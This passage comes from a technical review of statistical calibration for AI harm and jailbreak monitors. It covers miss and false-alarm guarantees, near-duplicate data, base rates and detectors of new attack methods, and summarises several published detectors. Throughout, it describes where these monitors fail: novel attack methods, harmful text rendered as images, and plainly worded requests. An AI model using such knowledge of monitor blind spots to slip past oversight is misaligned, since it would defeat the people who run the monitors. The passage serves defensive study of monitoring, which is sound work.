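Both promises concern harmful items as a whole. Suppose that 95% of harmful messages ask for help with phishing and 5% ask about poisons, and that the reference set contains nothing close to any of the poison requests. An operator calibrates on 199 harmful messages, 189 about phishing and 10 about poisons, with ε = 10%. Then k = 200 × 0.9 = 180. The poison requests have the ten largest distances, so r is the 180th smallest phishing distance. The monitor catches about 180/190 of phishing requests, or 94.7%, and no poison requests. Its overall detection rate is 0.95 × 94.7% = 90%, as promised.

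Collecting more examples in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the poison requests would still be the farthest 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a doctor whose forecasts could be right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each category separately. Vovk's spam filter, set to a 5% error rate overall, made errors on an average of 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of ordinary email. With a separate threshold for each, both rates were about 5%.

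In a harm monitor, each category gets its own reference examples, calibration examples and radius, and the monitor alerts if a new item falls within any of the radii. The operator doesn't need to know the item's category first, because a harmful item falls within the radius for its true category with probability at least 1 − ε, and the other radii can only add alerts. The operator can choose a different ε for each category, such as 1% for poisons and 20% for phishing.

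Each category needs the full number of examples, so ten categories with a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence need 590 calibration examples instead of 59. Ten separate promises at 95% also leave a sizeable chance that at least one fails. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the operator can set δ to 0.5% for each, which requires 104 examples per category, or 1,040 in total. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. Rare categories are the hardest to fill. If poison requests are 5% of harms, a random sample needs about 1,180 harmful messages to yield 59 of them, so a team would probably have to search for them specifically.

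Separate calibration protects only the categories that someone has defined. Barber and colleagues describe a blunter method that covers every group above a given size, defined or not. It sets ε for the whole monitor to the miss rate wanted within each group multiplied by the minimum group size, as a share of all harms. For a 10% miss rate in any group that makes up at least 5% of harms, ε is 0.5%. This works because missing more than 10% of such a group would mean missing more than 0.5% of all harms.

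The operator in the example has just enough data for this, since 1/(199 + 1) is 0.5%. The radius becomes the largest of the 199 distances, which belongs to a poison request. A radius that large may well flag much harmless traffic too. For predictions of a numerical quantity, Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method that protects every group of a given size can do much better.

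### Why no method covers every input

The strongest guarantee would apply to each individual input, so that the monitor would alert on any given harmful message with probability at least 1 − ε. Vovk, building on an argument by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions.

The proof starts with a harmless message that nobody has sent before, such as a recipe for rye bread. We then imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that messages almost identical to this recipe are harmful. Such messages are so rare that the calibration data would almost certainly contain none of them, so the data and the monitor would be the same in both worlds. The monitor has to alert on the recipe with probability at least 1 − ε in the second world, so it must do so in ours. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other message, so the monitor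 alerts on almost everything. The exception is an input that recurs exactly, because past copies can show whether it is harmful.

The average promise implies a weaker one about individual inputs. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, showed that at most a share s of inputs can have a miss rate above ε/s. With ε = 1%, at most 10% of harmful inputs have a miss rate above 10%, and at most 2% have one above 50%. When s equals ε, the bound is 100%, so the monitor could still always miss the same 1% of harmful inputs.

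### Near-duplicates

All these counts assume that the N examples are separate pieces of evidence. Near-copies of the same attack break this assumption and cause two problems.

Near-duplicates shrink the distances, as successive states of a drone flight do. The nine harmful examples in the earlier table gave a radius of 0.26 for ε = 20%. Suppose each attacker had also sent a slightly reworded copy, at distance 0.01 from the original. Then N = 18 and k = ⌈15.2⌉ = 16, but every example's nearest neighbour is its own copy, so all 18 distances are 0.01 and so is the radius r. A new attack at distance 0.15 would have raised an alert with the old radius but doesn't with the new one. A random split doesn't prevent this, because it often puts one of the pair in the reference set and the other in the calibration set.

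The other problem is that N is larger than the number of independent examples. If a team keeps all the copies of an attack on the same side of the split, the distances are realistic again, but 300 calibration prompts from ten attackers still amount to only ten independent examples. For a harmful prompt from a new attacker, the lowest average miss rate the team can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%, rather than 1/301.

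*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) covers this kind of data, with several observations from each source. An item from a new source isn't exchangeable with the whole collection, because items from one source tend to resemble each other. The paper's simplest remedy is to draw one example at random from each source and calibrate on those. If the sources are exchangeable, the drawn examples and the next item are too, and N in the formulas becomes the number of sources. The high-confidence promise also requires the sources to be independent.

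Calibrating on one example per source discards most of the data, and a different random draw can give a different radius. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) keeps every example but gives each source the same total weight. With K calibration sources, each source has weight 1/(K + 1), split equally among its examples, and r is the smallest distance within which the examples' weights add up to at least 1 − ε. With 19 sources, an attacker who sent 100 prompts counts for 1/20, the same as one who sent a single prompt. The average promise holds for this rule, but the smallest ε it allows is still 1/(K + 1).

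The reference set can keep all the variants, as long as none of them come from the calibration sources. Extra copies only add balls to the alert zone. Examples should also be grouped by origin, not by similarity. If two unrelated people send nearly the same attack, both examples should stay, because they are real evidence that harms recur.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a source. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, found that one released set of attack prompts was built around a single harmful request. The prompts differed mainly in their suffixes, the strings of text added to get the request past safety training. The paper replaced that set with one containing 850 different requests, and removed duplicates and any overlap between calibration and evaluation data. For a new request that uses the same attack method, 850 may be a fair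 count. But all 850 prompts share one attack template, so for a harmful request that uses a new method, they are closer to one example. The full collection has twelve families of attack, but three are versions of the same paraphrasing method. Counting those three as one leaves ten methods, which puts a floor of about 9% on the average miss rate for a new method.

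## How many false alarms does the guarantee cost?

The bound on misses holds for any fixed distance measure, but a poor one causes more false alarms. If the distances were random numbers, a radius that catches 95% of harmful items would also flag 95% of harmless ones.

### A floor under the false-alarm rate

The number of false alarms depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

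One such event is that the monitor alerts. Its probability is the detection rate for harmful items and the false-alarm rate for harmless ones, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

Calibration makes the detection rate at least 1 − ε, and therefore

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − ε − TV.

Like the guarantee itself, this is a statement about averages over calibration sets.

Suppose the distances to the nearest known harm fall into four bands, with these invented shares:

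| Distance | Harmful items | Harmless items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 40% | 5% | +35 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30% | 15% | +15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Over 0.6 | 10% | 50% | −40 |

TV is the sum of the positive differences, which is 50%. An operator who tolerates 30% misses can set r to 0.4. The floor on the false-alarm rate is then 70% − 50% = 20%, and the actual rate is also 20%. To cut misses to 10%, the operator has to raise r to 0.6. The floor rises to 40%, but the actual rate is 50%, because the extra band holds a larger share of the harmless items than of the harmful ones. Each further cut in the miss rate tends to add more false alarms than the last.

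The inequality also gives the minimum total variation distance (TV) needed to meet a specification. For example, a 5% miss rate with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 94%, whatever the threshold.

The bound is also tight. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper on detecting hidden patterns in networks, cites the general result that the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV. In the example, r = 0.4 achieves this minimum, with 30% misses and 20% false alarms.

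Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to software meant to detect AI-written essays. Suppose one student's writing is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI's, and the university requires a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for every student. Then no detector can catch more than 6% of AI-written essays.

The bound is easy to misuse, though. A detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate can't exceed TV, so good performance proves that TV is large. As Garland points out, poor performance doesn't prove that TV is small, because the problem may be the detector itself.

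For a distance-based monitor, TV can compare either the distances or the original texts, images or states. The TV between distances can never be larger than the TV between the originals, because an embedding can discard a difference between two inputs but can't create one. If the distances overlap heavily, the current monitor will have many false alarms, but another embedding, or a method that doesn't use embeddings, might do much better.

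### Coverage of 95% with false alarms of 100%

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how high the false alarm rate can get. It tests an analogue of a harm monitor, a detector for hallucinations, meaning language model answers that the supplied documents don't support. The detector alerts when an answer is far from its source documents, whereas a harm monitor alerts when the distance to a known harm is small. The calibration is otherwise the same, with a threshold set from the ranks of the scores of known hallucinations.

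Sinha averaged three scores. The first was one minus the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the answer and that of any source document. The second came from a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the third was the share of words in the answer that resembled nothing in the documents. With ε = 5%, the results on four data sets were:

| Data set | Where the errors came from | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
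|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Coverage was close to 95% everywhere, as the theory predicts, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The detector avoided false alarms completely only on the artificial errors, where the swapped answer tends to be about a different subject. Testing on those errors alone would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

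The figures for RAGTruth and WikiBio are rough because both rest on few faithful texts. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 faithful answers and has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 95%. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contained errors, which leaves at most about 19 faithful ones out of 238.

The HaluEval result is worse than chance. An alarm that went off at random 94.5% of the time would have caught the same share of errors without flagging 5.5% of the faithful answers. The erroneous answers were slightly farther from their sources on average (0.33 against 0.30), but their scores were also more spread out. The threshold had to drop to 0.06 to include the closest of them, and every faithful answer in the test scored above that, so all of them were flagged. A single cut-off on this score therefore failed completely, though this doesn't show that the score contains no information.

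Accepting more misses hardly helped. With ε at 20%, coverage on HaluEval fell to 81%, but the false-alarm rate was still 90%. A much larger commercial embedding model from OpenAI didn't help either, as it also flagged every faithful answer. The best alternative, a pair of models that judge whether one text implies another, flagged 57% of faithful answers at 93% coverage.

Sinha then gave the documents and answers to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked whether each answer was faithful. GPT-4o-mini had a false-alarm rate of 7% (confidence interval 3% to 14%), although an appendix gives 11%. It caught only 67% of the errors, so comparing it with a detector at 95% coverage would be unfair. When Sinha lowered the embedding detector's coverage target to 67% to match, the detector's false-alarm rate was still about 78%.

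The judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 60 percentage points. By the inequality above, the total variation distance between the faithful and erroneous cases must be at least about 0.6, allowing for sampling error. The text therefore contained evidence that distinguished the two, but the distance score had lost most of it. The judge had no guarantee because nobody had calibrated it, but a calibrated score could in principle use its verdicts.

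Sinha argues that the problem gets worse as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. In samples of 30 errors per data set, 73% of GPT-3's errors were invented facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or inferences. The argument seems plausible, but the two models were answering different kinds of questions, so the difference may come from the task rather than the model. All the models that produced the errors are also several generations old. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a distance can fail than of how often one fails today.

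Harm monitors face the equivalent problem when a harmful item shares its topic and wording with many harmless ones. A worried parent and someone planning to hurt people could both ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and an embedding may put their questions very close together.

### Subtracting the distance to safe examples

A monitor can reduce false alarms by using safe examples too. Feldman and colleagues score each item by

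s(x) = (distance to the nearest harmful example) − (distance to the nearest safe example)

and alert when s(x) is low. Take two messages that are both 0.30 from the nearest known harm. The first is 0.05 from a known safe message and the second is 0.60 from one. A monitor that looks only at known harms must treat them alike. With subtraction, their scores are 0.25 and −0.30, and the operator can alert on the second without alerting on the first.

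The guarantee still holds because the second term doesn't depend on the harmful examples. For a fixed set of safe examples, subtracting this term defines a new measure of dissimilarity between x and each known harm, and the nearest-neighbour theorem applies to any such measure. Calibration works as before, but the result can be negative, so it is now a threshold on the score rather than a radius.

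With squared Euclidean distance, the alert zone around each known harm also changes from a ball to a region with flat sides, because subtracting one distance from the other cancels the squared terms in x. Each safe example adds one flat boundary, which can shrink the zone on that side.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this score to work well. If an operator knew the true probability densities of harmful and harmless items, the best possible test would alert wherever the ratio

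p(x given harmful) / p(x given harmless)

is above some cut-off. Among all tests with a given miss rate, this likelihood ratio test has the fewest false alarms. In practice nobody knows the densities, but one can estimate them by putting a small bell-shaped bump on each example and averaging the bumps. If the bumps are narrow, the nearest one dominates the average, and for bumps of variance h

log of the estimated density ≈ −(squared distance to the nearest example) / 2h + a constant.

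Doing this for both kinds of example and subtracting gives

log of the estimated ratio ≈ [(squared distance to nearest safe) − (squared distance to nearest harmful)] / 2h + a constant.

A high likelihood ratio therefore corresponds to a low value of s(x), computed with squared distances. Feldman and colleagues conclude only that one can hope the score will do well. The likelihood ratio is optimal when it uses the true densities, but estimates from a few dozen examples in hundreds of dimensions may be far from them.

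In simulated drone flights around unseen obstacles, the score caused fewer false alarms than distance to unsafe states alone or distance to safe states alone, across the range of miss rates. Using only safe states worked badly because a new flight could start far from every recorded one and set off the alarm without being in danger. Of the standard classifiers calibrated for comparison, only a random forest that gave equal weight to the two classes did about as well as the score.

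On the flights toward a gate, principal component analysis and its curved variant, both fitted to about 100 safe flights, produced fewer false alarms than the small neural network trained on the same flights. They also produced fewer than CLIP, the large pretrained image model. CLIP was trained on an enormous range of pictures, but the monitor only needed to tell one view of a gate from another. Feldman and colleagues expect that larger models might do better with more data, but the biggest general-purpose embedding won't necessarily give the fewest false alarms.

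Adapting an embedding to the task can help text monitors too. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, took a general text-embedding model and trained it further to put harmful texts near one another and away from harmless ones. They grouped each class into clusters and measured the cosine distance from a new text to the nearest harmful cluster centre, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b. Their harm score is

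1 / (1 + exp((d_h − d_b)/T)),

where T is a constant. It depends only on d_h − d_b, so it ranks texts exactly as an unsafe-minus-safe score would.

On four benchmarks of prompts, question-and-answer pairs and conversations, the extra training raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. The detector's chance of ranking a random harmful text above a random harmless one was within 1.7 points of that of a separate trained classifier using the same embedding. Qiu and Li tuned their threshold on validation data, so their detector has no guaranteed miss rate.

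### Can hidden states do better?

A language model's internal activations may separate harmful from harmless items better than a general text embedding does, because the model has to work out what a request means to answer it. Two detectors from 2026 test this. Both set their thresholds on harmless examples to limit false alarms, so neither guarantees a maximum miss rate, but their error rates show how well activations separate the two groups.

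The first is SALLIE, the detector that takes a vote among the nearest stored activations. Azov and colleagues tested it on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. The attacks included both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. Some arrived as text and others as images. The results for three small open models were:

| Model | Input | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
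|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 29% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 34% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0% | 11% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 60% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 72% | 0% |

The Phi-3.5 results on images are the most encouraging. With a different choice of layers and threshold, SALLIE missed only 2.5% of the image attacks and raised no false alarms on 460 harmless images. Allowing a 5% miss rate on that test set would therefore have led to almost no false alarms. The text results are weaker, because lowering the miss rate from 23% or 34% to 5% would require a looser threshold and produce more false alarms than the table shows.

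Some complete failures are also not visible in the averages. With Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image attacks from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, Astra, which consisted of malicious text drawn as a picture. Astra made up 22% of all the image attacks, so a threshold calibrated to miss only 5% of such a mix would have to be loose enough to catch most of the Astra attacks. That might raise the false-alarm rate from zero.

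Gemma-3's activations contained the information needed to catch the Astra attacks. When Azov and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole input, instead of taking only the last position, misses on Astra fell to 24% and the false-alarm rate on images was 1.7%. But averaging also pushed false alarms on text above 80%, which made the representation useless for text.

They also ran a competing detector, RCS-KCD, which works much like the drone monitor. It measures the distances to the 40th-nearest harmless and 40th-nearest malicious examples in a learned space and subtracts one from the other. With Phi-3.5 it missed fewer text attacks than SALLIE but flagged 32% of harmless text. With Gemma-3, its results on text varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so subtracting distances does not correct for an unstable embedding.

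The second detector watches the model's activations while it writes its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, argue that a jailbreak can disguise its purpose in the prompt, but that the purpose shows once the model starts producing harmful instructions. They summarized 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions by the centre and spread of their activations at eight layers. As the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), TrajGuard computes

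(distance to the harmless region) − (distance to the malicious region),

using a distance that allows for how widely each region spreads in each direction. The order of subtraction is reversed, so a high score is the bad sign here. After smoothing, if the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the model and asks it to judge whether the text so far is harmful. Only if it answers yes does the system stop the response.

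The team tested 12 kinds of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful requests, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded 52% to 75% of the time on average without a defence, and 2% to 10% with TrajGuard. These rates differ slightly from miss rates because a model sometimes refuses an attack by itself. On Vicuna-7B, success fell from 75% to 5%, so roughly one in fifteen of the attacks that would have worked still got through.

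TrajGuard caused few false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, it stopped none of 200 ordinary instructions. Of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, 37% already counted as false alarms with no defence, presumably because the model itself refuses many of them, and TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points.

However, this result is mostly due to the judge. When Liu and colleagues removed it and used the distance score alone, false alarms on harmless inputs rose from 1.0% to 18.4%, even though they had set the threshold so that at most 0.5% of harmless validation examples would exceed it. The distance score still works well as a first filter that takes little compute, since the judge had to check only about 6% of ordinary instructions.

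### How many alerts are real?

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be far too high when harm is rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are for harmful messages.

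In general, if a share π of items is harmful, the share of alerts that are real is

π(1 − ε) / [π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)α],

taking ε and α as the actual miss and false-alarm rates. With π at one in 10,000 and ε at 5%, this gives:

| False-alarm rate α | False alarms per million messages | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
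| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The conformal guarantee is the same in every row, but the time needed to read the alerts varies. At one minute per alert, reading those in the second row would take about 168 hours and find 95 harmful messages.

Test sets with a high share of attacks can hide this problem. About 60% of the inputs in the SALLIE test were attacks, and with Gemma-3, 97% of the alerts were correct. If one input in 10,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, SALLIE would catch 74 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs and raise about 34,000 false alarms, so about 0.2% of its alerts would be correct.

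An operator could reduce false alarms by sending the alerts to a second, more careful judge. Suppose the judge confirms 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. About 590 of the 10,094 alerts above would remain, and 90 of them (15%) would be real. But the judge would dismiss five real harms, raising the overall miss rate from 5% to almost 10%. The first stage's guarantee doesn't cover both stages together. To keep total misses to 5%, the operator could allow each stage to miss 2.5% of all harmful items. The first stage would then need a larger radius and would send the judge more alerts.

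Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of harmless data. SALLIE's best result on images was no false alarms in 460 harmless inputs, but the 95% confidence interval runs up to 0.8%. If the rate were 0.8% and one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of alerts would be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 independent harmless examples with no false alarms.

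## What changes if the threshold is calibrated on safe or familiar examples instead?

An operator can instead calibrate on safe examples, which are much easier to collect than harmful ones. The monitor then measures how far a new item lies from them and alerts when the distance is unusually large. This method, called conformal anomaly detection, limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

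### The alert rule

The operator applies split calibration to the harmless examples, n of which form the calibration set. For a new item at distance t from the reference set, the conformal p-value is again

p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as t) / (n + 1),

and the monitor alerts when p ≤ α. The direction of the rule is reversed, because a small p-value now means that the item looks unlike safe traffic.

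As an invented example, suppose that n = 19, α = 10%, and the five largest calibration distances are 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.66. For a new message at distance 0.55, only one calibration distance is at least as large, so p = 2/20 = 10% and the monitor alerts. For a message at distance 0.45, three are at least as large, so p = 4/20 = 20% and the monitor does not alert.

By the rank argument, a new harmless item that is exchangeable with the 19 has a 2/20 chance of being among the two farthest and setting off the alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires at least 99 harmless examples. Most operators can find that many, but the false-alarm rate still varies from one calibration set to another. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the actual rate can exceed 1.5% even with a 1% target and 1,600 calibration examples. Under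 the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

The calibration examples also have to be harmless. Suppose an operator takes 99 messages from ordinary traffic, and the five with the largest distances are attacks that nobody noticed. A new attack with a slightly smaller distance than those five then has a p-value of at least 6/100, so a monitor with α = 5% misses it. Unnoticed attacks in the calibration set don't raise the false-alarm rate, but they make similar attacks harder to catch.

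### Near known harm or far from known safe

| | Near known harm | Far from known safe |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for calibration | Harmful ones that resemble future harms | Harmless ones that resemble future harmless traffic |
| Error with a limit | Misses, at most ε | False alarms, at most α |
| Error without a limit | False alarms | Misses |
| New kind of harm | Missed if it is far from every known harm | Caught if it looks unusual, missed if it looks ordinary |
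| Harmless novelty | No alert, unless it is close to a known harm | Often a false alarm |

A monitor of hidden activations shows both weaknesses of the second design. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that records how a model's activations change from layer to layer on 200 clean examples, then alerts when the changes for a new input are far from the usual ones. It flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks built on a role-play template, depending on the model. But it flagged only 27% of undisguised harmful requests on Llama-3, compared with 92% on a larger Qwen model. The monitor responds to unusual inputs rather than to harm, so it can miss a plainly worded harmful request that looks much like an ordinary question.

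Min and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the average rates on four models ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. Part of the excess may come from how they calibrated the threshold. They computed each layer's averages and spreads from all 200 examples, which makes those examples look more typical than new ones. They left each example out of its own comparison only in the last step, when combining the layers. The nearest-neighbour theorem doesn't cover this partial leave-one-out.

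Even detectors built to handle unfamiliar harmless inputs flag some of them. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested its detector for jailbreaks in text and images on harmless prompts that share features with attacks. The detector flagged 7% of role-play prompts and 18% of prompts with safety-sensitive wording. Two competing detectors flagged between 9% and 34% of the role-play prompts. A conformal threshold wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because its bound covers harmless items only if they are exchangeable with the calibration examples.

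If harmless traffic drifts, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on the size of the drift. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a general result on non-exchangeable data to alarms on industrial signals. When every calibration example has equal weight, it gives

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

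Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with the new score and the i-th score swapped. If every dᵢ is 0.05, a 1% target guarantees only a rate below 6%.

### Using known harms in the score

An operator who calibrates on harmless examples can still use harmful ones to build the score, because the false-alarm bound requires only the harmless examples to be exchangeable. The obvious way is to train a classifier on both kinds and calibrate it on harmless examples held back from training.

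Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, show that using known outliers is valid but doesn't always help. A model trained only on normal examples can detect more outliers than a two-class classifier, especially when the data have many dimensions and known outliers are scarce. On other data, known outliers help a lot. In an experiment in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), a score trained without them detected far fewer outliers.

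Liang and colleagues therefore compute two p-values for each item, one against normal examples and one against known outliers. They use the second to re-weight the first, so that an unusual item counts as more suspicious if it also resembles the known outliers. The result is no longer a valid p-value, so they calibrate it again on normal examples. The method can also pick the best of many models while keeping the bound on false alarms. Trying several models and keeping the one that raises the most alerts produces far too many false alarms. In their experiments, the method often did almost as well as the best single model chosen with hindsight, and sometimes better.

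Harmless examples can also improve a monitor whose miss rate is bounded, as in the score that subtracts the distance to safe examples. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on malicious conversations, which limits the share of attacks that get through. Its score combines a jailbreak classifier with a measure of how unusual a message is compared with harmless ones, and it refused fewer harmless conversations than the classifier alone. Both kinds of example can improve a score, but the kind used for calibration determines which error is limited.

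### Limiting the share of false alerts

When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can leave almost every alert false. An operator may prefer to limit the expected share of alerts that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m items and a tolerated share q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
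3. Flag the items with the k smallest p-values.

With ten messages and q = 20%, the cut-offs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three messages. It doesn't flag the fourth because its p-value of 0.09 is above the cut-off of 0.08.

The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, and an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works despite this dependence if the normal items are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The expected share of false alerts, again averaged over calibration sets, is at most q times the share of normal items in the batch. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with 1,000 calibration examples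 and q = 20%, 18% of alerts were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

Other ways of combining p-values are less robust. Fisher's test sums −log p over a batch to judge whether the batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculated that if the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

Suppose a batch of a million messages contains 100 harmful ones and q = 10%. For 100 alerts, the p-value cut-off is 100 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001, and a p-value that small requires at least 99,999 harmless calibration examples. A second limit for harm monitors is that the procedure counts an alert as false only if the message comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A new kind of harmless role-play prompt doesn't, so an alert on it counts as a correct detection, and the guarantee can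 hold even when most alerts are for harmless messages.

### Detecting a new method of attack

Familiar examples can also be harmful ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on known attacks and tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a new method. An alarm means that the attack method is new, not that a prompt is harmful. This warning would be useful to anyone running a monitor that flags prompts close to known harmful examples, because the monitor's bound on misses can fail when attacks stop resembling the collected ones.

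Qian and colleagues call an attack method applied to a particular model a source. Their detector, Persist-3, works in five steps:

1. It takes the attacked model's hidden activations for each prompt and reduces them to at most 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
2. It measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the result to the centre of each known source.
3. It converts each distance into a p-value, using calibration prompts from that source.
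4. For each source, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts. A high average is evidence against that source.
5. It takes the lowest of these averages and raises an alarm if this stays at or above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of a group, relative to how widely the group spreads in each direction. For a point z and a group with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

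(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point 3 above the mean on both has a squared distance of (3/1)² + (3/3)² = 10. The first number contributes nine times as much as the second because a deviation of 3 in that number is much more unusual for the group.

The detector uses the lowest average because a prompt from one known source will normally be far from the others. A small p-value against one source therefore doesn't show that the prompt comes from outside all of them, so an alarm requires evidence against every source. For a single prompt, this means using the largest p-value. If the prompt comes from known source j, the largest p-value is at least pⱼ, so it is at or below α with probability at most α.

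P-values need to be combined differently when they all test the same hypothesis. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) computed one p-value at each of three layers of a medical language model to test whether a question belonged to the model's specialty. A small p-value at any layer is evidence that the question falls outside the specialty. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of layers, or doubling the average, keeps the false-alarm bound regardless of how the layers depend on one another.

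The single-prompt guarantee doesn't carry over to averages of ten prompts, so Qian and colleagues proved separate bounds. For a known source, −log p averages about 1. If the alarm threshold τ is above the source's average, the bound on the probability of a false alarm falls exponentially with the square of the gap between them. In their main test τ was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 8%. With 99 calibration prompts per source, the theorem would limit the chance of a false alarm at any one moment to about 8%, too loose to be useful over a long stream. They chose τ from validation streams and acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee a particular alarm rate for a threshold chosen this way.

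A second theorem shows that the probability of detecting a new source approaches 100% as the window grows, provided the average evidence from that source exceeds τ against every known source. The required window length depends largely on the smallest excess over τ. With ten known sources, 99 calibration prompts per source and an excess of 1, guaranteeing a 95% detection rate requires a window of 68 prompts, whereas Persist-3 uses ten.

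Qian and colleagues tested the method with eleven attack methods and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 330 runs, they held out one attack method and used only the others to set the threshold. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and in the detection test it switched to the held-out attack at prompt 501. They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream after raising the p-values to allow for sampling error, and SR-RAW, which skips that adjustment.

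| Detector | New method detected | Alarms on streams from one known source | Alarms on streams that switch between known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |
| SR-RAW | 72.0% | 8 of 1,835 | 0% |

Persist-3 failed to detect the new method in more than half of the streams, even with 500 prompts. The detection rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW. When Qian and colleagues split the same prompts differently and used shorter streams, Persist-3 detected 41% of the switches to a new method and raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams.

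The methods that escaped detection were the ones closest to a known source. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. This largely follows from the design, because the detector raises an alarm on the same evidence that defines the distance. Qian and colleagues also proved that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. Two attacks can produce the same distribution when they differ only in directions that the reduction to 32 numbers discards.

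They then added the detectors to two existing jailbreak filters and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. In a replay of recorded attacks, Persist-3 raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 47.1% with one filter and from 30.4% to 37.4% with the other. These figures assume that the stricter review stops every harmful response. The streams contained only attack traffic, so this test doesn't measure how often the detector would raise alarms on ordinary users.

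### Running both monitors at once

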